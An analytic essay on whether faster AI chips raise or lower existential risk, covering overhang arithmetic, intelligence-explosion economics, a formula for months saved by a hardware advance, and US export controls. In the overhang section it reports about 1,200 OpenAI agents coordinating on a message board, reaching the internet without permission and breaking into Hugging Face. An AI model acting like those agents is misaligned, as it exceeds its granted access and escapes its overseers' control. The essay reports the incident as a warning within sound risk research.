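The simplest mistake is to multiply the wrong numbers. For example, multiplying Kent's three credences as if they were separate steps gives 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.00004, which is 250 times lower than his own figure of 0.01.

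A subtler mistake is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose a forecast has five steps, and each has a 50% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance that all five happen is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But suppose they share a hidden cause. In half of all possible worlds the technology is easy and each step has a 90% chance, while in the other half it is hard and each has a 10% chance. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but now

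0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.30

so the whole chain is nearly ten times as likely. Kent's steps may be linked like this, because a theory strange enough to allow new measurements may also be strange enough to allow new computing. Links can also work the other way. If an early success frightens governments into imposing controls, the later steps become less likely.

Small errors in several steps can also add up. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI would match humans by estimating how much compute this would take and how fast available compute was growing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of her premises held up well, but her central estimate, in the 2050s, now looks about 20 years too late.

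For example, suppose AI needs a trillion times more compute than it has. Spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency all help close the gap, and their gains multiply. If each grows by 50% a year, closing the gap takes about 23 years. If each doubles every year, it takes about 13.

Forecasters can also leave out whole routes to the same result. Besides post-quantum measurements, Kent considers new physical laws connected with consciousness. He gives these a credence of 0.2, with 0.12 for much more powerful computing in theory and 0.01 for the medium term, the same medium-term figure as for measurements. The chance that at least one route produces such computing in the medium term is therefore between 0.01, if they always succeed together, and 0.02, if they never do. The figure for measurements alone may be only half the total, and even the total excludes routes nobody has thought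 of.

Nuclear energy came by a route of that kind. In 1935 a careful forecaster could have multiplied the chance that bound pairs of neutrons exist by the chance that carbon and beryllium would exchange them as Szilard proposed. The result would have been close to zero, which was correct for Szilard's device but far too low for nuclear energy. A forecaster can partly guard against this error by adding a probability for "some other way", but has to guess how large it should be.

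## How faster hardware could raise or lower the risk from AI

Faster chips could make an AI catastrophe more likely in several ways, but they could also make one less likely. Bostrom discussed many of these effects in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he concluded that more hardware seems bad on balance if the lives of future people count. Someone who cares only about people alive today has more reason to want faster progress, because those people may die this century unless advanced technology saves them.

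### Less time, cruder methods and more developers

The simplest danger is that cheaper compute brings powerful AI sooner, so researchers have less time to learn how to control it. The last step of this argument is the weakest, because a lost year matters only as much as the safety research people would have done in it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that this research becomes more useful as superintelligence approaches, since researchers then know better which methods developers will use to build it. Faster chips would bring that knowledge forward along with the danger, so the lost year may be one of the less useful ones for safety research.

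Bostrom also worried that with enough compute, developers could produce a capable system by brute force, without understanding how it works. Such a system is probably harder to make safe. This argument is weakest where it assumes that developers with less hardware would have built something they understood better. Today's leading systems already come from training that adjusts billions of numbers automatically, so faster chips may have already done most of the harm they can do in this way. A shortage of compute would push companies towards more efficient methods, but these aren't necessarily easier to understand.

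Cheaper hardware also lets more developers build a given system, and Bostrom thought that small projects were less likely to take care over safety. If each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 3% with three developers and 26% with 30. But the leading companies can buy the better chips too. If they already have a stronger system that works as intended, it may protect everyone from a small project's weaker one. An increase in the number of developers is therefore most worrying if a system of a given ability stays dangerous even when other people have better ones.

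### How one system becomes half a million copies

Bostrom's remaining worry was hardware overhang, in which the hardware is already in place when the software arrives. The first powerful AI system will then probably soon be one of many, according to AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*. If the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a time.

For example, suppose a company trains a system with 5 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days. Its machines must perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If one running copy of the finished system needs 10¹⁴ operations a second, the number of copies the same machines can run is

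copies = training compute / (training time in seconds × operations per second for one copy)

= 5 × 10²⁶ / (8.64 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁴) ≈ 580,000

This relies on four assumptions:

- The company uses all the training machines to run copies, and for nothing else.
- The machines do as many useful operations a second when running copies as when training. They often do fewer, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory.
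- The machines have enough memory for all the copies.
- One copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. This would be about right for a system with a trillion parameters that writes 50 words or pieces of words a second, at two operations per parameter for each.

The last assumption matters most, because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need.

| Operations per second for one copy | Copies on the same machines |
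|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5.8 million |
| 10¹⁴ | 580,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 5,800 |
| 5.8 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |

Better software can create an overhang even if the hardware stays the same. LessWrong uses the term "computing overhang" for a situation in which new algorithms use existing machines far more efficiently. It cites a report by the US president's science advisers on a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster machines contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms about 43,000. If one copy of an AI system at first needed a whole set of machines, a software gain of that size would let the same machines run 43,000 copies.

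If a company with more hardware also builds a larger system, the number of copies it can run grows more slowly than its compute. With four times as much compute, it might double both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Each copy would then need twice as much compute to run, so the company could run twice as many copies as before, each more capable.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much research such copies could do. OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours of work. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for errors, the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. By the same method, the 580,000 copies in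 the example would do the work of about 5 million researchers, because each one writes quickly and works without stopping.

Chan and colleagues assumed that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. That may be wrong for the first such systems, since companies can often get better results by paying for a system to work on a problem for longer.

It is also uncertain whether running many copies of an AI would cause an abrupt change. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, doubts that any number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. An overhang that produced many mediocre AI researchers might therefore change little. If the copies were good enough to cause an abrupt change, people would have less time to respond and less chance of limiting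 the AI's access to hardware. Bostrom saw one advantage in a sudden change because it would make a single project more likely to gain control, and he thought competition between several powerful groups could be dangerous.

### How faster hardware could reduce the danger

If powerful AI is safe, it might protect people from other dangers, and getting it sooner would leave them exposed for less time. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, made a simple model of this in *Differential Technological Development*. It used a survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. Spreading the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 gives a risk of about 0.16 percentage points a year. If safe AI would end those other dangers, getting it a year earlier would remove about that much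 risk.

Having one less year to prepare would also make AI itself more dangerous. In Open Philanthropy's example, 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%, so each year would lower it by 0.125 percentage points. On those numbers, getting AI sooner would still make extinction slightly less likely overall. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reaches the opposite conclusion. It puts the risk at 50% if superintelligence arrived immediately and assumes that each year of research would lower it by one percentage point.

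| Assumptions | Risk removed by a year of preparation | Other risk added by a year's delay | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's example | 0.125 points | 0.16 points | Sooner |
| The 2022 estimate, counting natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage | 1 point | 0.002–0.003 points | Later |
| The 2022 estimate for AI with Open Philanthropy's for other dangers | 1 point | 0.16 points | Later |

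The result depends mainly on how much a year of preparation achieves, and both figures for that are guesses. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* accepts that the danger from future technologies such as synthetic biology is the best argument for developing AI sooner. But faster AI could also make those dangers arrive sooner. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

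*Superintelligence 27* reports a more speculative argument for speed from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so something must usually prevent this. The obstacle probably isn't hostile superintelligence, because that would spread visibly too. If the obstacle lies ahead of us, other dangers deserve more weight and AI deserves less. But the obstacle may be behind us, since life may rarely begin, and then the argument gives no reason to hurry.

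Faster chips could also help safety researchers, who need compute to run experiments on AI systems. Sandberg (2018) notes that speed can be valuable because it makes one event happen before another, as when a doctor diagnoses an illness before it becomes serious. In AI, researchers need to learn how to control a system before somebody builds it. Faster chips do little to change which comes first if they speed up safety research and AI development equally. They help most if companies give safety research a larger share of their compute, or if a lack of compute is holding back safety research more than other work.

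### Whether slowing AI work builds an overhang

Some people concerned about AI have argued against slowing down because a pause would create an overhang of unused hardware. If developers always use most of the available hardware for their best systems, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of copies of a system. But suppose governments stopped companies from training larger systems until better chips let the same budget buy ten times the compute. When the pause ended, a company could make a tenfold jump in compute without first building and studying the systems in between.

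Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this argument in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual to those living through it, but too fast for other animals to adapt. An AI that used much of the world's compute might likewise find better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand faster systems could soon follow. They think AI could become much more efficient because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much power as a large light bulb.

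Their best objection seems to be that if training a system takes more compute than running it, an overhang appears as soon as training ends. In the earlier example, the 580,000 copies appear without any pause, on machines that the company was fully using until the day before. Constant use of the hardware prevents this only if one copy needs a large share of the machines.

Their last objection is that encountering ever smarter AI as quickly as possible wouldn't teach people how to make it safe, because nobody knows how to grow a system that reliably cares about what its designers want. I would put this less strongly, since weaker systems can reveal problems while people can still recover from them. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on security tests, set up a message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into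 the company Hugging Face. This was a useful warning, but people need time to act on it, so the incident supports building systems in small steps more than building them quickly.

The case against a pause also depends on chips continuing to improve during it. AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips, so a long pause in training would probably reduce investment in new ones. A pause that also covered chip development would add little to the overhang. Anyone who fears an overhang therefore has more reason to slow hardware development than to speed up software. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then rushed to build far more hardware. That would undermine his use of the argument without showing that the argument is wrong.

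### Whether AI research could speed itself up

Faster chips would matter less if AI could improve itself without them. Bostrom described progress as the effort and skill put into improving AI, divided by the difficulty of improving it. *Superintelligence 6* summarises his view that effort would grow quickly once the AI did most of the work itself, and that the difficulty would probably fall. He concluded that a fast or moderately fast transition to superintelligence was likely.

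The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that such predictions rest on inadequately supported assumptions about growth. Good ideas usually become harder to find. For instance, to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip, the industry came to need about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. One slow step can also hold up a whole process. Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than the resources behind it, since exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in tasks such as chess and weather forecasting.

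Economists have since tried to measure whether AI could overcome these obstacles. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, sceptics often ask whether AI could design better chips fast enough. The newer debate is about software alone, because a company can use better software almost at once, while new chips take years to manufacture.

Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in quality each time the total research effort so far doubles. If AI does all the research, better software means more or better researchers. Progress then speeds up if r is above 1, because each gain in quality increases research effort by more than the next gain requires. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

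Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate from the average of the underlying figures that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The figures behind this calculation also imply that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of discovery, which is odd because researchers often duplicate each other's work. If doubling them only doubled the pace and r stayed the same, reaching the tenfold speed-up would take about two years, which is still very fast. The value of r is more doubtful, because its plausible range extends below 1 for two of the three areas. The estimates of r also come from a period when compute was growing rapidly,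 so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware.

Because AI does not yet do all the research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each improvement in AI currently helps researchers. It measures improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On its rough figures, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Staff at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. That is 9% a point, and reaching 15% would have required productivity to rise about ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high.

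The same index partly supports Thorstad. Each tenfold increase in compute has added about 15 points, so steady gains on the index need exponentially more compute. But Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point is rising, so a later point may help researchers more than an earlier one did, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Tadepalli separates how many research tasks AI can do from how cheaply it does them. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even with unlimited compute

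maximum research output = output of humans alone × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of it on another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times the human output if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. This is Thorstad's point about slow steps in mathematical form. Automating more tasks raises the limit, but getting near it takes enough AI labour, which on fixed hardware has to come from efficiency.

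In Tadepalli's simulations, both kinds of progress were fast enough for an explosion 49% of the time. Slow progress in efficiency was usually the obstacle. In the fifth of simulations where efficiency improved slowest, none produced an explosion, compared with 85% where it improved fastest. The 49% is an incomplete forecast because Tadepalli counted only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they would need for training and experiments.

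### Whether experiments need more chips

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether more researchers can make up for less compute, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and research compute from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages. If researchers and compute are good substitutes, the companies should have shifted their spending strongly towards compute.

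Their answer depended on what they counted. With plain compute, they found an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means that if wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per worker. Labour could then largely replace compute. They also tried counting the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models:

near-frontier experiments = x × (research compute / compute for the largest training runs)

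Here x is above 1 if researchers can learn from smaller experiments. Counted this way, each experiment needed more compute as models grew, and the elasticity was about zero. If so, extra researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments, and a software explosion would stall.

The evidence cannot settle which version is right. It consists of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the result if the true ratio stayed constant, but a large change in the true ratio over the decade could.

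AI researchers might escape the limit by learning more from small experiments, which would raise x. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models. But simply running more AI researchers has not yet worked well. Cunningham and colleagues report a test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but almost stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

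### How much chips would matter

These disagreements lead to different views of how much a better chip would matter.

| If this is true | Could AI research accelerate on fixed hardware? | Effect of better chips |
|---|---|---|
| r is above 1 and labour can replace compute | Yes | They could start the acceleration sooner, but stopping new chips would not end it |
| Progress needs near-frontier experiments | Not for long | They speed up research if companies use them for experiments and not only for larger models |
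| r is below 1 | Not for long | More compute remains a main source of progress |
| The best methods work only at large scale | Until the methods outgrow the machines | They could release gains from methods people already have |

If experiments have to be nearly as large as a company's largest training run, a company that doubles both the size of that run and its research compute can do no more experiments than before. To speed up research, it has to use more of its new chips for experiments. Better AI can also bring in money for more chips, so progress might accelerate through hardware even if software alone could not sustain the acceleration. That would take longer, because companies have to build factories and data centres.

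DeepSeek's V3 model illustrates the last row. According to Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities?*, export controls limited the company's access to the best chips, but its final training run took only 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1. This is weaker evidence that clever methods can replace hardware than it appears, because the most important of DeepSeek's methods work best at large scale, so their full value depends on having more compute.

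Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this with the formula

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute for training. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100, and doubling the compute doubles it to 200. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is still 100, because the company lacks the compute to use its better algorithms. Doubling the compute now raises capability to 400.

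If this is even partly right, AI systems working on fixed hardware could accumulate methods that bring little benefit until better chips arrive. The next chip would then have a much larger effect than past chips of the same quality. But developers may have favoured methods that work at large scale only because they expected more compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that, with hardware fixed, AI researchers might look for methods suited to smaller training runs, and a rapid acceleration might still be possible.

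## Estimating what one hardware advance would change

Chip companies and research funders have to decide on individual projects before economists settle whether AI research will accelerate. They can estimate how much sooner a project would bring powerful AI, and then how its earlier arrival would change the risk. These estimates are rough, but making them shows which unknowns matter most.

### Effective compute and how fast it grows

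Forecasters combine money, hardware and methods in one quantity:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Effective compute is the compute a company would need to get the same results with an older method. If a company doubles its spending, buys chips that do 1.5 times as much per dollar and finds a method that needs a third of the compute, its effective compute is multiplied by 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9. *Transformative AI and Compute* takes this division into spending, hardware and methods from Cotra's 2020 forecast.

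The growth rates multiply in the same way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts yearly growth at 3.5 times for the cost of training leading models and 1.49 times for chip performance per dollar. Their product is 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI also reports.

The hardware figure is fairly firm. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a 90% range of 36% to 66% for annual growth in price-performance. But growth was uneven, at only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, after which price-performance roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips became dominant. These figures use the top speeds on specification sheets, which real programs rarely reach.

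Estimates of algorithmic progress vary far more. Those collected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* range from 1.1× to 300× a year, partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* keeps the training data and the model's size fixed and finds about 1.6× a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute that any model has needed to match a given level of ability, which fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Developers who are catching up can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, but whoever builds the first system of a new kind has no larger model to copy. High catch-up rates are therefore better evidence of how quickly dangerous abilities would spread than of when they would first appear.

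The statistics are also fragile. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b is the quality of its methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With a Δb of 0.297 and a k of 0.168, the factor is about 6. But k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. If it were 0.12, as in the newest family, the same Δb would give about 12.

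Multiplying the three growth rates can also count a gain twice. Suppose a company buys chips that run faster with less precise numbers, then rewrites its software to use them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by a self-described non-expert, points out that developers may call the resulting speedup algorithmic progress, although the chip's higher speed already includes it. It estimates that the core algorithms have improved by only about 30% a year since 2018, excluding the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

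### A tenfold gain in price-performance

Suppose powerful AI arrives when effective compute reaches a certain level, and effective compute multiplies by g every year. A sudden tenfold gain in price-performance does at once what growth would have done in

years saved = ln 10 / ln g

This formula doesn't include the required level, so an assessor doesn't have to know how much compute a superintelligence needs. The formula applies as long as that level is at least ten times what companies already have and growth stays steady until they reach it.

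If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, g is 15. The advance would then save 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months.

| Estimate of yearly algorithmic progress | Factor | g, with compute growing fivefold | Time saved by a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, core algorithms only | 1.3 | 6.5 | 15 months |
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6 | 8 | 13 months |
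| A widely cited estimate from 2024 | 3 | 15 | 10 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (range 1 to 50) | 6 | 30 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI author's best guess (80% range 2 to 50) | 10 | 50 | 7 months |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 16–60 | 80–300 | 5–6 months |

The estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of nearly 50, but the time saved differs only by a factor of three, because the formula uses logarithms.

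A hardware advance saves more time when other progress is slower. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, half as fast as the compute used in leading training runs. Training compute can outgrow the supply of chips only while companies keep training for longer or devoting more of their chips to a single run. If its growth slowed to a factor of 2.5 a year and algorithms improved by a factor of 1.6 a year, g would be 4 and a tenfold hardware gain would save 20 months.

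The formula also treats algorithmic progress as independent of hardware, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM. As Epoch AI describes the results, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the progress attributed to new ideas may therefore come from one old idea that becomes more effective as companies buy more compute.

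If all measured algorithmic progress were of this kind, growth in compute alone would determine the pace of progress. A tenfold gain in price-performance would then save ln 10 / ln 5 years, or 17 months, instead of 10 months. This is an extreme case, and the researchers extrapolated from tiny experiments, of at most 10¹⁸ operations, to runs of 10²³. But it shows that a forecaster can underestimate the effect of a chip by attributing gains from hardware to algorithms.

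### From months saved to a change in risk

The next step uses two numbers from the debate over whether speed is safer. Let b be the risk that a year of preparation removes, and d the yearly risk from other dangers that safe AI would end. Then

change in risk = years saved × (b − d)

Any further harm from cheaper hardware, such as a larger overhang, would need a separate term.

| Assumptions | b | d | Change if AI comes 10 months sooner | Change if it comes 20 months sooner |
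|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's example | 0.125 points | 0.16 points | −0.03 points | −0.06 points |
| The 2022 estimate | 1 point | 0.0025 points | +0.85 points | +1.7 points |
| The 2022 estimate for AI, with Open Philanthropy's for other dangers | 1 point | 0.16 points | +0.71 points | +1.4 points |

The growth rate g affects only the size of the change. The sign of the change depends on whether b is larger than d. Studying algorithms or chips cannot show which is larger, so an assessor with limited time should spend it on estimating b.

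For a population of 8 billion, bringing AI forward by 10 months would cause 57 million expected deaths on the assumptions in the last row. Stopping the chip would cause about 2.4 million on Open Philanthropy's assumptions. Kent's limit for colliders, less than one expected death, would rule out both choices, so it can't be used to choose between them.

### What the formula leaves out

A laboratory result takes years to become a product, and ordinary chips improve in the meantime. At 49% a year, they become 3.3 times better in three years and 7.3 times better in five. A device that is ten times better than today's chips but takes five years to reach the market will be only 1.4 times better than its competitors. With g at 15, it then saves about six weeks instead of 10 months. If it takes just under six years, it has no advantage left. This assumes that the new device doesn't improve while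 its makers prepare it for sale, so it underestimates a technology with a lot of room to improve.

Companies may also change their budgets when prices fall. Let ε be the percentage by which they increase the compute they buy for each 1% fall in its price. The time saved becomes ε × ln 10 / ln g. If ε is 1, spending stays on its old path and the time saved is still 10 months. If ε is 0.5, companies keep much of the saving and the time saved is 5 months. If ε is 1.5, it is 15 months. We can't infer ε from recent spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, but its revenue and its expectations have been rising too.

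The maker of a new chip may keep part of the gain as profit. In Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. But Epoch AI compared what Google pays to have its chips made with the price Nvidia's customers pay, which includes a large profit.

Chips are also only part of the cost of computing. If they account for half of it, making them ten times cheaper per operation cuts the total by 45%. The same budget buys 1.8 times as much compute, which saves less than three months. A company that has run out of electricity gains nothing from a cheaper chip that uses as much energy per operation as the old one. This limit matters because the power needs of leading AI supercomputers have doubled every year, according to Epoch AI, and a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

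Memory is another limit, especially for running a finished system. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) explains that AI agents differ widely in how much memory they need for each unit of computation, and in how fast that memory must be. A chip's specification sheet can therefore give a poor idea of what the chip will do. Nvidia has designed the Rubin CPX chip for running models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

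An advance that only makes models cheaper to run does not directly bring forward the training of a more capable system, but it adds to the overhang by letting the owner run more copies once that system exists. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of getting a given test score from a model already falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, so a tenfold cut in running costs equals 12 to 17 months of the usual decline. Gains in running and training are also becoming harder to separate, because developers now train models partly by running them on practice problems and rewarding good answers.

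### Photonic, neuromorphic and quantum computers

The trend in price-performance already includes large jumps, so only a gain beyond the trend should count. Nvidia's GB300, for example, offers 2.3 times the performance per dollar of its older H100. In the formula, that gain would translate into powerful AI arriving nearly four months sooner, but a forecaster who expected the 49% yearly trend to continue had already allowed for jumps like this one.

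New kinds of computer could break the trend, but they are starting from a very small base. Epoch AI's data on AI chip sales cover 24 types of chip up to the end of 2025, and none is photonic, neuromorphic or quantum.

A photonic chip calculates with light. Beams passing through a network of tiny optical parts can do the multiplications and additions that make up most of the work in a neural network, and the light loses little energy on the way. However, the data arrive as electrical signals, so the chip has to convert them into light and then convert the results back. Light is also hard to store, so the memory is still electronic.

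Suppose, for illustration, that multiplications make up 70% of the cost of computing and a photonic chip does them ten times more cheaply. The other 30% stays the same, so the overall gain is

1 / (0.3 + 0.7/10) ≈ 2.7

Ordinary chips improve by that much in two and a half years. If the photonic chip takes longer than that to reach the market and does not improve before then, it saves no time.

A more optimistic forecaster might give photonics a 5% chance of beating the electronic chips of its day tenfold, with all costs included. The average time saved would be 5% of 10 months, or about two weeks. But this estimate assumes that photonics saves either 10 months or nothing, so it is more useful to name a result that would justify a fresh assessment. That result might be a complete machine, including its memory and converters, that trains a large model at a third of the usual cost. A record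 speed for the optical part alone would not be enough.

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain, where a nerve cell uses the most energy when it sends a signal. They save energy if most of a network's units stay silent most of the time, which is true of some AI systems but not others. An attempt to exploit the same property in software is a reason for caution. In 2019, researchers reported training one network 3.5 times faster on an ordinary processor than on a specialised AI chip. By 2021 the method had not spread, partly because it works only on networks that are mostly silent.

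Quantum computers promise enormous gains on a few problems, such as finding the factors of large numbers. Training a language model mostly means doing simple arithmetic on a huge amount of ordinary data, which a quantum computer is slow to load. Nobody has shown a practical method that would make this training much cheaper. Until somebody does, the best value to put into the formula is a gain of 1, and since ln 1 is zero, the time saved is zero. (Kent's post-quantum devices would need new physics and a separate forecast.)

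On these figures, no single candidate looks likely to move the date by more than a few months. That weakens the case for stopping any one project, but not the case for worrying about hardware progress as a whole, because ordinary improvements of 49% a year compound to a tenfold gain every six years.

### Who could act on such a forecast

No public body seems to review chip research for the risk that it will speed up the development of dangerous AI. Funding agencies judge whether a proposal is good science, and export officials decide who may buy a finished product.

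A review board acting alone would also find it hard to achieve much, because a rival may soon sell an equally good chip. If that happens before powerful AI arrives, the date in the simple model above does not move. A board could make a large difference only if it covered every serious competitor, or if the discovery was so unusual that nobody else was likely to make it soon.

### What export controls cover

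The strongest existing controls on AI hardware are American rules about who can buy it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) builds on an October 2022 rule that restricted sales of advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment. Since then, the US government has tightened and loosened its policy.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | A broader rule adds controls on chips and on the trained parameters of some AI models. The government never enforces it. |
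| January 2026 | Officials begin to judge sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, where they had normally refused them. |
| May 2026 | Guidance confirms that the controls cover foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. |
| November 2026 | A new rule covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and formally cancels the rule of January 2025. |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said the January loosening was needed to preserve American leadership in AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, officials approved the export of 879,868 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional records cited in Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). These chips may not all have been delivered, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. If all of them had arrived and been as fast as an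 H200, their combined computing power would have been nearly 60% of that of the world's largest known AI data centre.

Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will provide the computing power of more than about 750 H100s to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, because chips sent there may end up elsewhere.

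That threshold allows a lot of computing by the standards of a few years ago. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s can do about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, enough to train the 100-billion-parameter model described at the start. The threshold also allows more as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, the same chips could match a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in less than four years. At tenfold a year, it would take less than two.

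By early December 2026, Congress was close to adding three more measures to the annual defence bill, which it had not yet passed. The last lawmaker whose consent was needed had given it, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The Chip Security Act is meant to track where chips go, and the Match Act targets chip-making equipment, including equipment from allied countries.

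### The case against controls, and proposals for stricter ones

Critics say the controls hurt American companies. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) wants the defence bill kept free of measures that would harm the AI chip industry. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, defeated a bill that would have given American buyers priority. Losing Chinese sales can be expensive. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

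Smugglers also get chips past the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling is as much an argument for enforcing the controls better as for abandoning them. China still seems to be short of computing power, since Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, built with Chinese chips, has only 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

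For the risk of a hostile superintelligence, a more serious objection is that export controls affect who gets the chips, while chips keep getting better and more numerous. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so a chip refused to a Chinese company probably goes to an American one. This may reduce the number of leading developers, but it hardly slows the leaders. The US government also says openly that it wants to stay ahead, which is a different aim from giving everyone more time.

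Limits meant to slow everyone would need an international agreement. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares propose banning anyone from owning more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI methods. No government has adopted anything like this.

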